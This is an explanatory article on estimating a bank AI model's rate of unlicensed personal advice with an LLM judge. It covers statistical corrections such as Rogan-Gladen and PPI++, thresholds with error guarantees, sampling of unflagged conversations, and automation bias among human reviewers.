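Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.5 for the bank. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, so its scores can do little to worsen the estimate.

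Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to another, using 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide and so covered most of the scale.

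Their formulas give these margins for the bank's sample of 2,000:

| Method | 95% margin around 2.6% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.9 points |
| PPI | ±0.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.5 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is worse here than one that ignores the judge. The method uses the random sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and makes no direct use of the 2.5% violation rate found in it. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbots, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

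High agreement does not settle whether a judge is worth using. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends PPI only if the squared correlation between human and judge scores is at least 0.4. The bank's is almost exactly 0.4, although its judge agrees with people on about 97.5% of conversations. Arawjo also found that ordinary statistical tests on raw judge scores produce spurious findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The software released with the paper will not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

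Unlike PPI and PPI++, Rogan-Gladen can stay accurate when the violation rate changes. Suppose the true rate doubles the next month to 5.1%, the judge's error rates stay the same, and the bank reuses its old labels. The flag rate rises to 6%. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer, 5.1%, but PPI gives 4.6% and PPI++ only about 3.5%, because both rely on a sample from a month with fewer violations. Lee and colleagues confirmed this weakness of PPI in simulations. A bank that labels a new random sample every month should probably use PPI++. One that must rely on old labels is safer with Rogan-Gladen, if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

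### When two models share one calibration set

That proviso often fails when the model changes. Suppose version 4 of the bank's assistant gives personal advice as often as version 3 but words it more cautiously, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. If the bank corrects with the old figures, its estimate drops by about a quarter, from 2.6% to 1.9%, even though the true rate hasn't changed. A change in specificity can mislead even more. If the new version's style instead lowers specificity from 98% to 97%, the estimate rises to 3.8%, although the assistant is no worse.

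*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting judge scores with error rates measured on a different model can make estimates worse. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a judge decided whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with error rates measured on Qwen alone put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for it. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and the shared correction treated that difference as a difference in ability.

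Labelling answers from both models only partly solved the problem. PPI++ then put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval still excluded the true gap. Rogan-Gladen with separate labels gave an interval that ran from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

These wild results come from the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags violations and compliant cases at the same rate. A small J magnifies every error in the flag rate and the calibration. For the bank's judge, J is 0.78, so a one-point error in the flag rate becomes 1.3 points in the estimate. The flight-booking judge that raised so many false alarms has a J of about 0.17, so the same error becomes almost six points. In Fiedler's biology test, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

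Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them with its uncertainty, before using one calibration set for both. A clear difference is a good reason not to share the set, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost exactly level. For the bank, this means labelling some of version 4's conversations before claiming that version 4 is an improvement.

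### Finding the violations that the judge missed

All of these methods need labels on some unflagged conversations, and a normal review process produces none. If the bank calibrated only on its labeled flagged cases, every violation in the set would be one the judge had caught, so sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Every compliant conversation would be a false alarm, so specificity would appear to be zero. J would then be zero, and the correction would divide by zero.

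What reviewers can learn from flagged cases is how many flags are right, which for the bank is about 51%. That establishes about 2,050 violations but gives no upper limit. To find one, the bank must also read a random sample of the 96,000 unflagged conversations and add the two parts:

true rate = flag rate × share of flagged cases that are violations + (1 − flag rate) × share of unflagged cases that are violations

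*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents revealed something about their owners, then checked both flagged and unflagged posts in this way. People labelled 600 flagged posts and 361 randomly chosen unflagged ones, and found that the model had missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the unflagged posts. If the bank's judge missed violations in the same share of unflagged conversations, it would miss about 1,600, nearly as many as it catches.

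Estimating missed violations from a random sample of unflagged conversations takes many reviews because the violations are rare. If the judge misses 510, they make up only 0.53% of the unflagged conversations. A random sample of 500, a quarter of the reviewers' monthly capacity, would contain fewer than three on average, and about 7% of such samples would contain none. If reviewers found three, the 95% interval for the total missed would run from about 120 to 1,700, and the judge's sensitivity could be from about 55% to 95%.

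The bank can estimate the violation rate more precisely by choosing how many flagged and unflagged conversations to read. With 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged, the margin would be about ±0.4 points, slightly better than with PPI++ on a simple random sample of the same total size. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) proposes using a small first round of labels to decide where further labels should go. In its audit of AI labels on LinkedIn data, people checked 350 records and estimated that misses caused 91% of the bias, so the next round went to unflagged records. A small first round can mislead, though. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, a first round of 400 gave an estimate that misses caused 45% of the bias, when the true share was 12%.

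Reviewers can also sample more heavily where misses are likely. Dobi and colleagues use a separate risk score to give suspicious content a higher chance of selection, then weight each item by the inverse of that chance to keep the estimate unbiased. At the same labelling cost, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in Pinterest's samples. The bank could read more of the conversations that scored just below its threshold of 0.7, as long as every conversation kept some chance of selection. Its gain would probably be smaller than Pinterest's, because most of the violations that are easy to find are already in the flagged conversations. Relying too heavily on the risk score also makes the estimate less precise. In one of their simulations, the most aggressive weighting made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few items with a low chance of selection received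 very large weights and dominated the result.

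## Choosing which cases people review

The bank's judge flags 4,000 conversations a month, but human reviewers can read only 2,000. The bank could narrow this gap by setting two thresholds on the judge's score. The system would treat conversations above the upper threshold as violations (automatic rejection) and let those below the lower threshold stand (automatic release), both without human review. Reviewers would decide the cases in between.

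The bank could keep its existing threshold of 0.7 as the lower one and add an upper threshold of 0.9. Each customer whose case scores above 0.9 would get a standard letter withdrawing the advice. A wrong rejection would then confuse a customer who never received personal advice, while a wrong release leaves a customer acting on advice that the bank had no right to give. These errors do different kinds of harm, so the bank needs a separate limit for each.

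### What each trigger misses

Sending the middle band to people means they review the cases where the judge is unsure, which helps only if the judge tends to be unsure when it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on three small language models answering questions about company accounts. An answer counted as confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. On the main benchmark, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

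Wang then ranked all the answers by signs of doubt, such as the probability the model gave to its own words. Reviewers who read the most doubtful 20% would have found only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. A random 20% would have contained about 20% of them, so for one model this ranking was worse than chance. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, found 26% to 40%. But probes need access to the model's internals, and they became less accurate when Wang applied them to a different set of financial questions. Wang tested models that were answering questions, but a model judging compliance could be confidently wrong in the same way.

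Models can also be unsure for different reasons. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let a content-moderation model answer "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the definition doesn't settle this". Cases without enough evidence go to a senior reviewer, while a gap in the definition prompts a change to the policy. A simpler model combines these answers with other signs of doubt to predict whether the verdict is wrong.

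With GPT-4o mini on about 900 test cases, this cut escalations from 331 to 148. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38, but the formula appears to count the benefit of each caught error twice. Counting it once gives about $123, barely below the $127 cost of trusting the model on every case.

GovLLM sends cases to human review when its judges disagree, but this fails when the judges make the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong answer, so a rule based on disagreement would not have sent those questions to human review.

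Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The panel's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.391, provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 for a different panel of ten. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so shared errors may be less common on clearer rules.

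Escalating by severity means reading the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, however sure the judge is. The bank could escalate every conversation about more than £50,000, using account data that doesn't depend on the judge. This would miss small harms that add up, such as giving a thousand customers bad advice about £500 each. It could also fill the queue with compliant conversations, since most discussions of large sums break no rule.

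A novelty trigger escalates cases unlike those in the calibration set, such as the first conversations about a new pension product, because the judge's measured error rates may not apply to them. But many unusual conversations are harmless, and the trigger can miss violations that use familiar wording.

Suppose the assistant tells a customer with £2,000 that "people in your position do best with this fund", and every judge scores the reply 0.05. The judges are confident and agree, the sum is small and the product is familiar, so none of these triggers fires. Only random selection can bring the conversation to a reviewer. If the bank reads a random 500 of its 96,000 unflagged conversations, this one has about a 1 in 190 chance of being read, so random checks catch very few such violations.

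The other triggers leave such conversations unlabelled. Labels on escalated cases also arrive late when the review queue is long, as Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out for moderation systems in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*.

### How a threshold can carry a guarantee

A threshold of 0.9 doesn't by itself limit the error rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed in *Trust or Escalate* how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among automated decisions within a chosen limit. Their AI judges picked the better of two answers, but the same calculation works for the bank's automatic rejections.

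Suppose the bank wants to be 95% sure that at most 10% of these rejections are wrong. People first label 1,000 flagged conversations chosen at random. This would take half a month of review time, though the bank could spread the work over several months if neither the assistant nor the judge changed.

The bank starts with the strictest threshold and counts the false alarms among the labelled conversations above it. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing so few false alarms would be below 5%. If the bound is 10% or less, the bank lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops the first time the bound exceeds 10% and uses the last threshold that passed.

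| Threshold | Labelled cases above it | False alarms | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.5% | Yes |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11.1% | No |

The bank therefore uses 0.90. At 0.85, the observed error rate is still below 10%, but there are too few cases to rule out a true rate above 10%.

Testing many thresholds usually raises the risk that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the bank can only end up with a bad threshold if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

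Jung and colleagues tested the method on text summaries with 500 calibration cases, a 10% error limit and 90% confidence, repeating the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The method stayed within the limit in 90.8% of runs and automated 55.7% of decisions. Another rule, which trusted GPT-4 whenever its stated probability was at least 90%, automated 89.6% of decisions but stayed within the limit in only 42% of runs. A third rule, which set GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate without the upper bound, stayed within the limit in 47.5% of runs.

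Part of the problem was that GPT-4 overestimated how often people would agree with it. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge model examples labelled by several people, asked it to judge as each of them would, and averaged the results. This roughly halved the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on one benchmark. Their full system also tries cheaper models first and passes a case to a stronger one only when the cheaper model's confidence is low.

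The search works best if higher confidence reliably means fewer errors, because it stops at the first threshold that fails. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens as a judge has more answers to choose from. They restored it by first narrowing the answers to a shortlist. The bank's yes-or-no question avoids that problem, but *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* warns that the relationship may still fail in practice and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

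Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use simpler accounting. With a 10% budget, each correct automated decision in the calibration set earns 0.1 and each error costs 0.9. A threshold passes if the total is at least 1, a reserve large enough to cover an error on the next case. For 100 automated decisions with nine errors, the total is:

91 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.9 = 1

SCOPE therefore allows at most nine errors, while *Trust or Escalate*, at 95% confidence, would allow only four. SCOPE is more lenient because it keeps errors within budget on average across the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that lets through too many errors. A bank that calibrates once and relies on the result for months has good reason to prefer the stricter method.

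Both methods can leave people with most of the cases to review if the judge is weak. When the smallest of the four judges tested with SCOPE decided every case in a chatbot benchmark, it was wrong on 26.9% of them. With a target error rate of at most 10%, it decided only 24.6% of cases and was wrong on 9.7% of those. The largest judge decided 54.3% of cases with the same target.

More evidence can settle some uncertain cases without human review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an unsure judge search the web and try again, and mark a case for human review only if the judge remains unsure. Similarly, the bank could give its judge the customer's file for a second attempt. The second attempt needs its own threshold, and the bank must count errors from both attempts against the budget.

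### Why repeated attempts at one task are not independent

These calculations treat the labelled cases as independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the work of checking AI agents a judge could take over when the cases are not independent. Developers often test agents by having them attempt each task many times. If a booking site has a confusing form, five attempts at the same booking may all fail for the same reason, so the fifth adds little new information.

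The formula for correlated judges also works for correlated attempts. One dataset had 16 attempts at each of 32 simple web tasks, and attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.80. Each group of 16 was equivalent to about 1.2 independent attempts, so the whole dataset was equivalent to about 39, although the standard certificate used a sample size of 512.

With a 20% error budget, the standard certificate allowed the judge to decide 98% of cases in this dataset. Gan and colleagues then redrew the 32 tasks at random many times, keeping all attempts at a task together. The judge's error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of these resamples, although the certificate was supposed to limit this to 5%. With a 10% budget, the error rate exceeded the budget in 6.9% of resamples.

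Their alternative, a task-level bootstrap, uses this resampling to choose the threshold:

1. Choose 40 candidate thresholds, spread across the range of the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold, count the automated decisions and the errors within every task.
3. Draw the same number of tasks at random, allowing repeats and keeping each task's attempts together. Calculate the error rate, and repeat this hundreds of times.
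4. Accept the threshold if the error rate stays within budget in at least 99.875% of the draws. The permitted failure rate is 5% divided by 40, because each candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. Use the accepted threshold that automates the most cases.

The bootstrap is approximate and becomes more accurate with more tasks. In simulations, its guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials, even with 20 tasks. Methods with exact guarantees for small samples, such as using one attempt per task, certified nothing on any of the seven real datasets.

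With a 10% error budget and 95% confidence, the bootstrap let a small, specially trained judge decide 29.7% of customer-service dialogues and 58.5% of tasks on live websites. At six minutes per case, that would save about 30 hours of review per thousand dialogues and 59 hours per thousand web tasks. The judge's error rates on new tasks were about 1% for the dialogues and 3% for the web tasks.

All of these decisions were automatic rejections, in which the judge classified an agent as having failed. The method certified no automatic releases at a 10% budget on any dataset. This matters for compliance because a wrong release is usually more dangerous than a wrong rejection.

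A stronger judge did not always help. GPT-5.6-sol could decide 70.4% of the website tasks but none of the dialogues. Rescaling its scores would not change this, because the method depends only on how the judge ranks the cases. On the larger of two code-repair datasets, the method certified nothing, because hidden tests determined whether an agent had succeeded and the judge could not infer the result from the transcript.

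The evidence against the standard certificate is limited. The certificate clearly failed the resampling check on one dataset but passed on the others, and Gan and colleagues could not make it fail in simulations. Their results also come from a single training run. Still, there seems to be little reason not to use the bootstrap when cases come in groups, because it automated about as much as the standard method in their simulations.

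The bank's conversations are probably not independent, since hundreds of customers may ask about the same fund after seeing the same advertisement. The bank should therefore group conversations by subject before resampling. It should not expect to automate 30% to 59% of its decisions by rejection. Those rates were possible because agents failed about half of the dialogues and three-quarters of the website tasks. Only about 2.6% of the bank's conversations contain violations, so even a perfect judge with a 10% budget could reject at most about 2,850 of the 100,000.

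### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee limits how often the judge disagrees with the human labels. If reviewers consistently mistake subtle personal advice for general education, the judge can make the same mistake without it counting as a disagreement.

Future cases must also resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested one mismatch by calibrating the threshold on some chatbots' answers and applying it to answers from others. The method still stayed within budget in more than 90% of runs. A market crash might change the bank's conversations much more, and the old calibration set would not reveal the change.

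Even when both assumptions hold, a limit on the average error may offer almost no protection if violations are rare. The bank could release all 100,000 conversations unread and be wrong on 2.6% of them, which is within a 10% budget. A useful budget for releases has to be well below the violation rate.

The lower the permitted violation rate, the more labelled cases it takes to show that a system meets it. Even if reviewers find no violations, they need to label 29 cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, 299 to show it is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show it is below 0.1%.

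The average also gives a careless remark about £50 the same weight as advice that costs someone a pension. One ruinous release in 10,000 would hardly change the average. The bank could set a separate budget for conversations about large sums if it had enough labelled examples. Otherwise, it should exclude those conversations from automatic release, even though people would have more to review.

### Dividing the bank's 2,000 places

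In the calibration sample, 200 of the 1,000 flagged conversations scored above 0.9. The bank can therefore expect to reject about 800 of its 4,000 flags automatically and to send around 48 letters by mistake. The other 3,200 flags exceed its review capacity, and some of that capacity must go to random checks. The table shows one possible division, in which reviewers choose cases at random within each group.

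| Judge's score | Conversations | Review places | Violations corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 800 | 50 | about 750, mostly by letter |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3,200 | 1,450 | about 590 |
| Below 0.7 | 96,000 | 500 | about 3 |

This corrects about 1,340 violations, compared with about 1,025 if reviewers used all 2,000 places for randomly chosen flags. Reviewers find almost nothing in the 500 random checks, but without them the bank would have no estimate of what the judge misses. The 50 checks on automatic rejections are enough to detect a sharp rise in false alarms, but not a small one.

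Besides sampling more heavily from likely misses, the bank could collect more human ratings for the types of case where the judge's ratings predict people's decisions less well, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends. These might be conversations about pensions.

In the middle group, the bank could choose cases by how much a review would achieve. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, and the cost of the review. For example, a conversation with a score of 0.72 may deserve review before one with a score of 0.88 if the first customer is about to move £20,000 and the second has already lost £50. In the paper's test, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another, but the result depends on assumptions about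 which errors reviewers can fix. The bank should still pick some of the middle group at random, or its future calibration sets will contain only the cases that looked most urgent.

About 1,750 flagged conversations would remain unread, and roughly 710 of them would contain real violations. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.85 would remove about 400 conversations from the queue, but the bank could no longer guarantee that it would stay within its error budget. Raising the lower threshold would shorten the queue only by releasing conversations the judge had flagged. Unless the bank hires more reviewers or finds a quicker way to check these conversations, it should record them as unreviewed, not as compliant.

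## How well human reviewers catch errors

The plan for the bank's 2,000 review places relied on reviewers always deciding correctly. In practice, a reviewer sees the automated judge's score, say 0.83, before she decides whether the assistant gave personal advice. Her decision adds information only if she bases it on what she finds in the conversation, rather than agreeing mainly because the score is high.

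### Two ways to trust a judge too much

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and give too little weight to evidence against it. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows the machine despite contrary information, as when a reviewer confirms a false alarm. In an omission error, a person fails to notice the machine's mistake, as when a reviewer passes a violation because the machine did not flag it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for information that supports existing beliefs and discount the rest. For example, a reviewer who expects a violation may read a neutral remark about a fund as a recommendation.

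Automation bias can also corrupt the bank's measurements. The judge raised ten false alarms in the calibration set. Suppose the labellers had seen the scores and wrongly accepted five of those alarms. The judge's specificity would then appear to be 99% instead of 98%. The estimated violation rate would rise from 2.6% to 3.7%, which would add about 1,100 nonexistent violations a month to the estimate. The people who label a calibration set should therefore not see the scores, whether or not the bank's everyday reviewers do.

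### Do people improve on the score?

In an early test of human review in 2018, Green and Chen asked 554 online workers to read short profiles of 25 real defendants in US courts. The workers estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial, and some also saw a risk score from a statistical model. Workers who saw the score were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the score alone. Their false positive rate was 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for workers without the score and 10.1% for the score alone.

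The workers were also poor judges of when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on their cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to perform. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its upward influence on predictions was about 26% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. The participants were members of the public predicting future events, a task quite different from a compliance officer's review of a transcript.

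Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, came closer to the reviewer's job by asking people to check an AI's answers. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave their own estimate, questioned GPT-3.5 and revised their answer. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right exactly 75% of the time. People started at 55% and reached 71%, so they would have done better by accepting the model's answers. They moved towards the model's answer only about half as far when it was wrong, which shows some discernment.

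The second study gave people more time and more money. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with GPT-4's answer in front of them and about 20 minutes of online research per question. They got about 74% right, again close to the model's 75%. After their research they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any claim in an answer became surer of its conclusion. The bank's reviewers could make the same mistake. A judge's explanation for a flag might include the facts that the customer is 58, has £20,000 and asked about funds. A reviewer could confirm all of these without checking whether the assistant recommended anything.

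Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study and two scored lower than nearly all of them. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this only hints that seeing the same suggestion pulls good and bad reviewers towards the same result. Both models are now several generations old, and people may find a stronger model's mistakes harder to spot.

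### What happens when the flags disappear

The experiment closest to a compliance queue is a study of AI-generated product video ads by Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*. Automated judges flagged problems such as a suitcase with a misplaced wheel, and reviewers accepted or rejected each finding and added their own. Two reviewers later checked 60 of the same ads with every flag hidden. One was new to the ads and the other had reviewed them two weeks earlier.

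| Share of scenes marked "product wrong" | Flags shown | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ads, all reviewers | 58% | 26% |
| The reviewer who saw them both ways | 57% | 19% |
| Same reviewer, first 20 ads of the hidden round | 61% | 25% |
| Same reviewer, middle 20 | 50% | 21% |
| Same reviewer, last 20 | 59% | 12% |

Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, but only 26 of its 56 flags were right in a separate test against labels from people who had not seen its output. The flags may have helped reviewers see real defects, or reviewers may have just followed them. Part of the gap may be because the reviewed ads probably contained more defects than the test scenes did, since the judge flagged 70% of the scenes in those ads, compared with 47% in the test. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

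The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a rough estimate of how many scenes were defective. In the test, the judge caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 clean ones. If those error rates also held for the reviewed ads, a flag rate of 70% implies that about 65% of the scenes were defective, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 80%. In that case, the people working without flags missed about half of the defects or more, and the flags did more good than harm. The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that the judge's error rates were the same on the reviewed ads as in the test.

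The evidence of omission errors is clearer. On scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems that the judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. The script judge also passed the text in 60 of the 88 reviews where a person found something wrong with it. Those problems would have gone unrecorded if the software had skipped the script question whenever the judge passed the text, so it shows reviewers every question whether or not there is a flag. If the bank has several criteria, it should do the same, so that a reviewer who opens a conversation flagged for personal advice still answers the question about risk warnings.

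### Where automation bias is weak or absent

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias (one of them listed twice) and four that did not. Several of the studies that found bias tested online workers on tasks unrelated to their jobs, such as predicting reoffending. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found a much weaker bias.

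Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check the AI carefully. That is plausible, but money alone doesn't seem to be enough to make them do so. Bonuses made no significant difference in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, and in the second, people paid $15 for each correct answer still grew more confident in wrong answers. Knowledge of the subject may matter more than motivation. A count of studies also doesn't measure the size of the effect, and the expert studies differed from the others in more than their participants.

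An AI's suggestions can reduce people's biases. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people moderated online disputes between a powerful party and a weaker one. People working alone showed five biases in favour of the powerful party. Suggestions from an AI reduced most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another.

The bank's reviewers are professionals doing their own job, so they are probably less prone to automation bias than online workers. They also read similar conversations all month, and few experiments reproduce this.

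### Judging before seeing the score

The remedy with the best experimental support is having reviewers decide before they see the score. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared six ways of presenting a risk score, with 1,156 people predicting the behaviour of defendants and 732 predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan. In both settings, people did best when they made a prediction first, then saw the score and could change their answer. They also did better than people with no score when the score came with an explanation or was filled in as the default answer, but the improvement was smaller. Telling people after each case whether they had been right gave no reliable improvement over having no score.

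The remedy has limits. Under all six versions, people failed to learn to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it wasn't. Participants in the two studies by Recchia and colleagues also gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, but they still grew more confident in its mistakes. Those studies had no group that saw the answer first, so they can't show whether the initial estimate helped a little.

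The change is easy for the bank to make. The software hides the score until the reviewer has entered a verdict, then shows it, lets her revise, and stores both verdicts. The first verdict also serves as a label that the judge has not influenced. This works only if the queue doesn't reveal which conversations were flagged, because a reviewer who knows that every case has a flag already knows most of what the score would tell her. The bank can mix its 500 randomly chosen unflagged conversations into the queue. Hiding the score permanently would be a mistake if the flags in the advertising study really did help people find defects.

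Showing people arguments for both answers might also help. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave half the participants an AI-written argument for each side. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, but these participants were more often right when the model was wrong. The latter result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test.

### Planting known cases in the queue

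In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures for companies' carbon emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The workers believed that the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted errors. Workers caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying the definitions in the instructions. The bank's question is of that harder kind, since a reply can give personal advice without containing a false statement.

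This supports planting cases to measure how well reviewers catch errors. The other reason to plant cases is to make reviewers more careful, but Beck and colleagues did not test whether it does.

The bank could plant 50 known violations and 50 known compliant conversations each month, which would take up 100 review places. Giving some violations a low score would measure omission errors, and giving some compliant conversations a high score would measure commission errors. If reviewers caught 45 of the 50 violations, their sensitivity would be between about 79% and 96%. That estimate is useful for the team, but individual reviewers might see only five violations each, which is too few to rank them. The planted conversations must not trigger letters to customers or enter the monthly violation count. The bank also has to be sure of the correct answer for each one, so the result will probably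 overstate how well reviewers judge borderline cases.

### A second reviewer, and what disagreement means

Two people reading the same conversation separately should miss fewer errors than one person would, provided they don't make the same mistakes. They may well make the same mistakes if both have seen the same score. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate the quality of their work when the same suggestions have influenced them all. Agreement is therefore most informative when the bank measures it on verdicts that reviewers enter before they see the score.

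For serious violations, the bank's safer rule is to look again whenever either reviewer objects. In the advertising study, a single reviewer found nearly all the problems that the judge had missed, so a majority vote would have discarded most of those findings. Some of them may have been mistakes, but a third person can settle that. Double-reading 200 conversations a month would use a tenth of the bank's capacity. Agarwaal and colleagues did not compare single with double review, so their results support the rule only indirectly.

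In the same study, the same people agreed well on some questions and hardly at all on others. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.80 for which scenes to replace, 0.61 for whether the product was wrong, 0.26 for the script and 0.11 for the placement of captions. Carelessness would probably have lowered agreement on all the questions, so the low kappa for captions suggests that people had different ideas of what a well-placed caption is.

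The bank can use the same pattern. If one reviewer disagrees with everyone across many kinds of case, she may need training, or she may be the only one reading closely, and the planted cases will help show which. If experienced reviewers split over replies such as "people in your position often choose this fund", the criterion probably doesn't define where guidance ends and advice begins. More training won't fix that until someone decides what the policy means. Reviewers should have a third answer, "the policy does not settle this", like the one Bachar and colleagues gave their moderation model, because if they had to answer yes or no, a gap in the policy would look like human error. Those cases should go to the people who own the policy.

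### Time limits and rotation

Very short deadlines are probably harmful. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. But a minimum reading time would not necessarily solve the problem. In the advertising study, reviewers who saw no flags marked only 35% of scenes even when they spent at least 4.1 minutes, the typical time with flags. Reviewers who saw the flags marked 65%. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, though slower workers did better once the analysis accounted for other differences between people. Doing 20 minutes of research also made the freelancers more confident in wrong answers. The bank should give reviewers enough time to read a whole conversation, but the length of a review is only weak evidence of its quality.

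The argument for rotating reviewers is that their attention fades. The reviewer who saw the ads both with and without flags marked 25% of scenes in the first third of the round with flags hidden and 12% in the last third, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags on screen, the same person's marks on those ads did not decline. This is one reviewer, but there is similar evidence on a larger scale in software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and left 28% fewer comments. Some of that may be justified trust in the tool, but comments fell most where approvals rose most, which looks more like declining effort.

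Neither study moved reviewers to different work, so rotation might solve the problem they found, but this is untested. Rotation would also require each new reviewer to learn what counts as personal advice. Before reorganising the work, the bank could plant cases at the start and end of a shift to check whether its own reviewers become less accurate.

### Authority to reject or stop

A reviewer also needs to be able to act on what she finds. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard an output or stop the system. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq argues that this authority has to be practical. A reviewer who may reject any output but must clear several hundred by the end of the day has less practical authority than one with the time and backing to disagree.

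That is an argument, not an experimental result, but Beck and colleagues tested something related. Half of their workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure. These workers rejected fewer figures than the others and accepted more of the wrong ones. The effect was small, and overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The result still suggests that people tend to choose the answer that takes less work.

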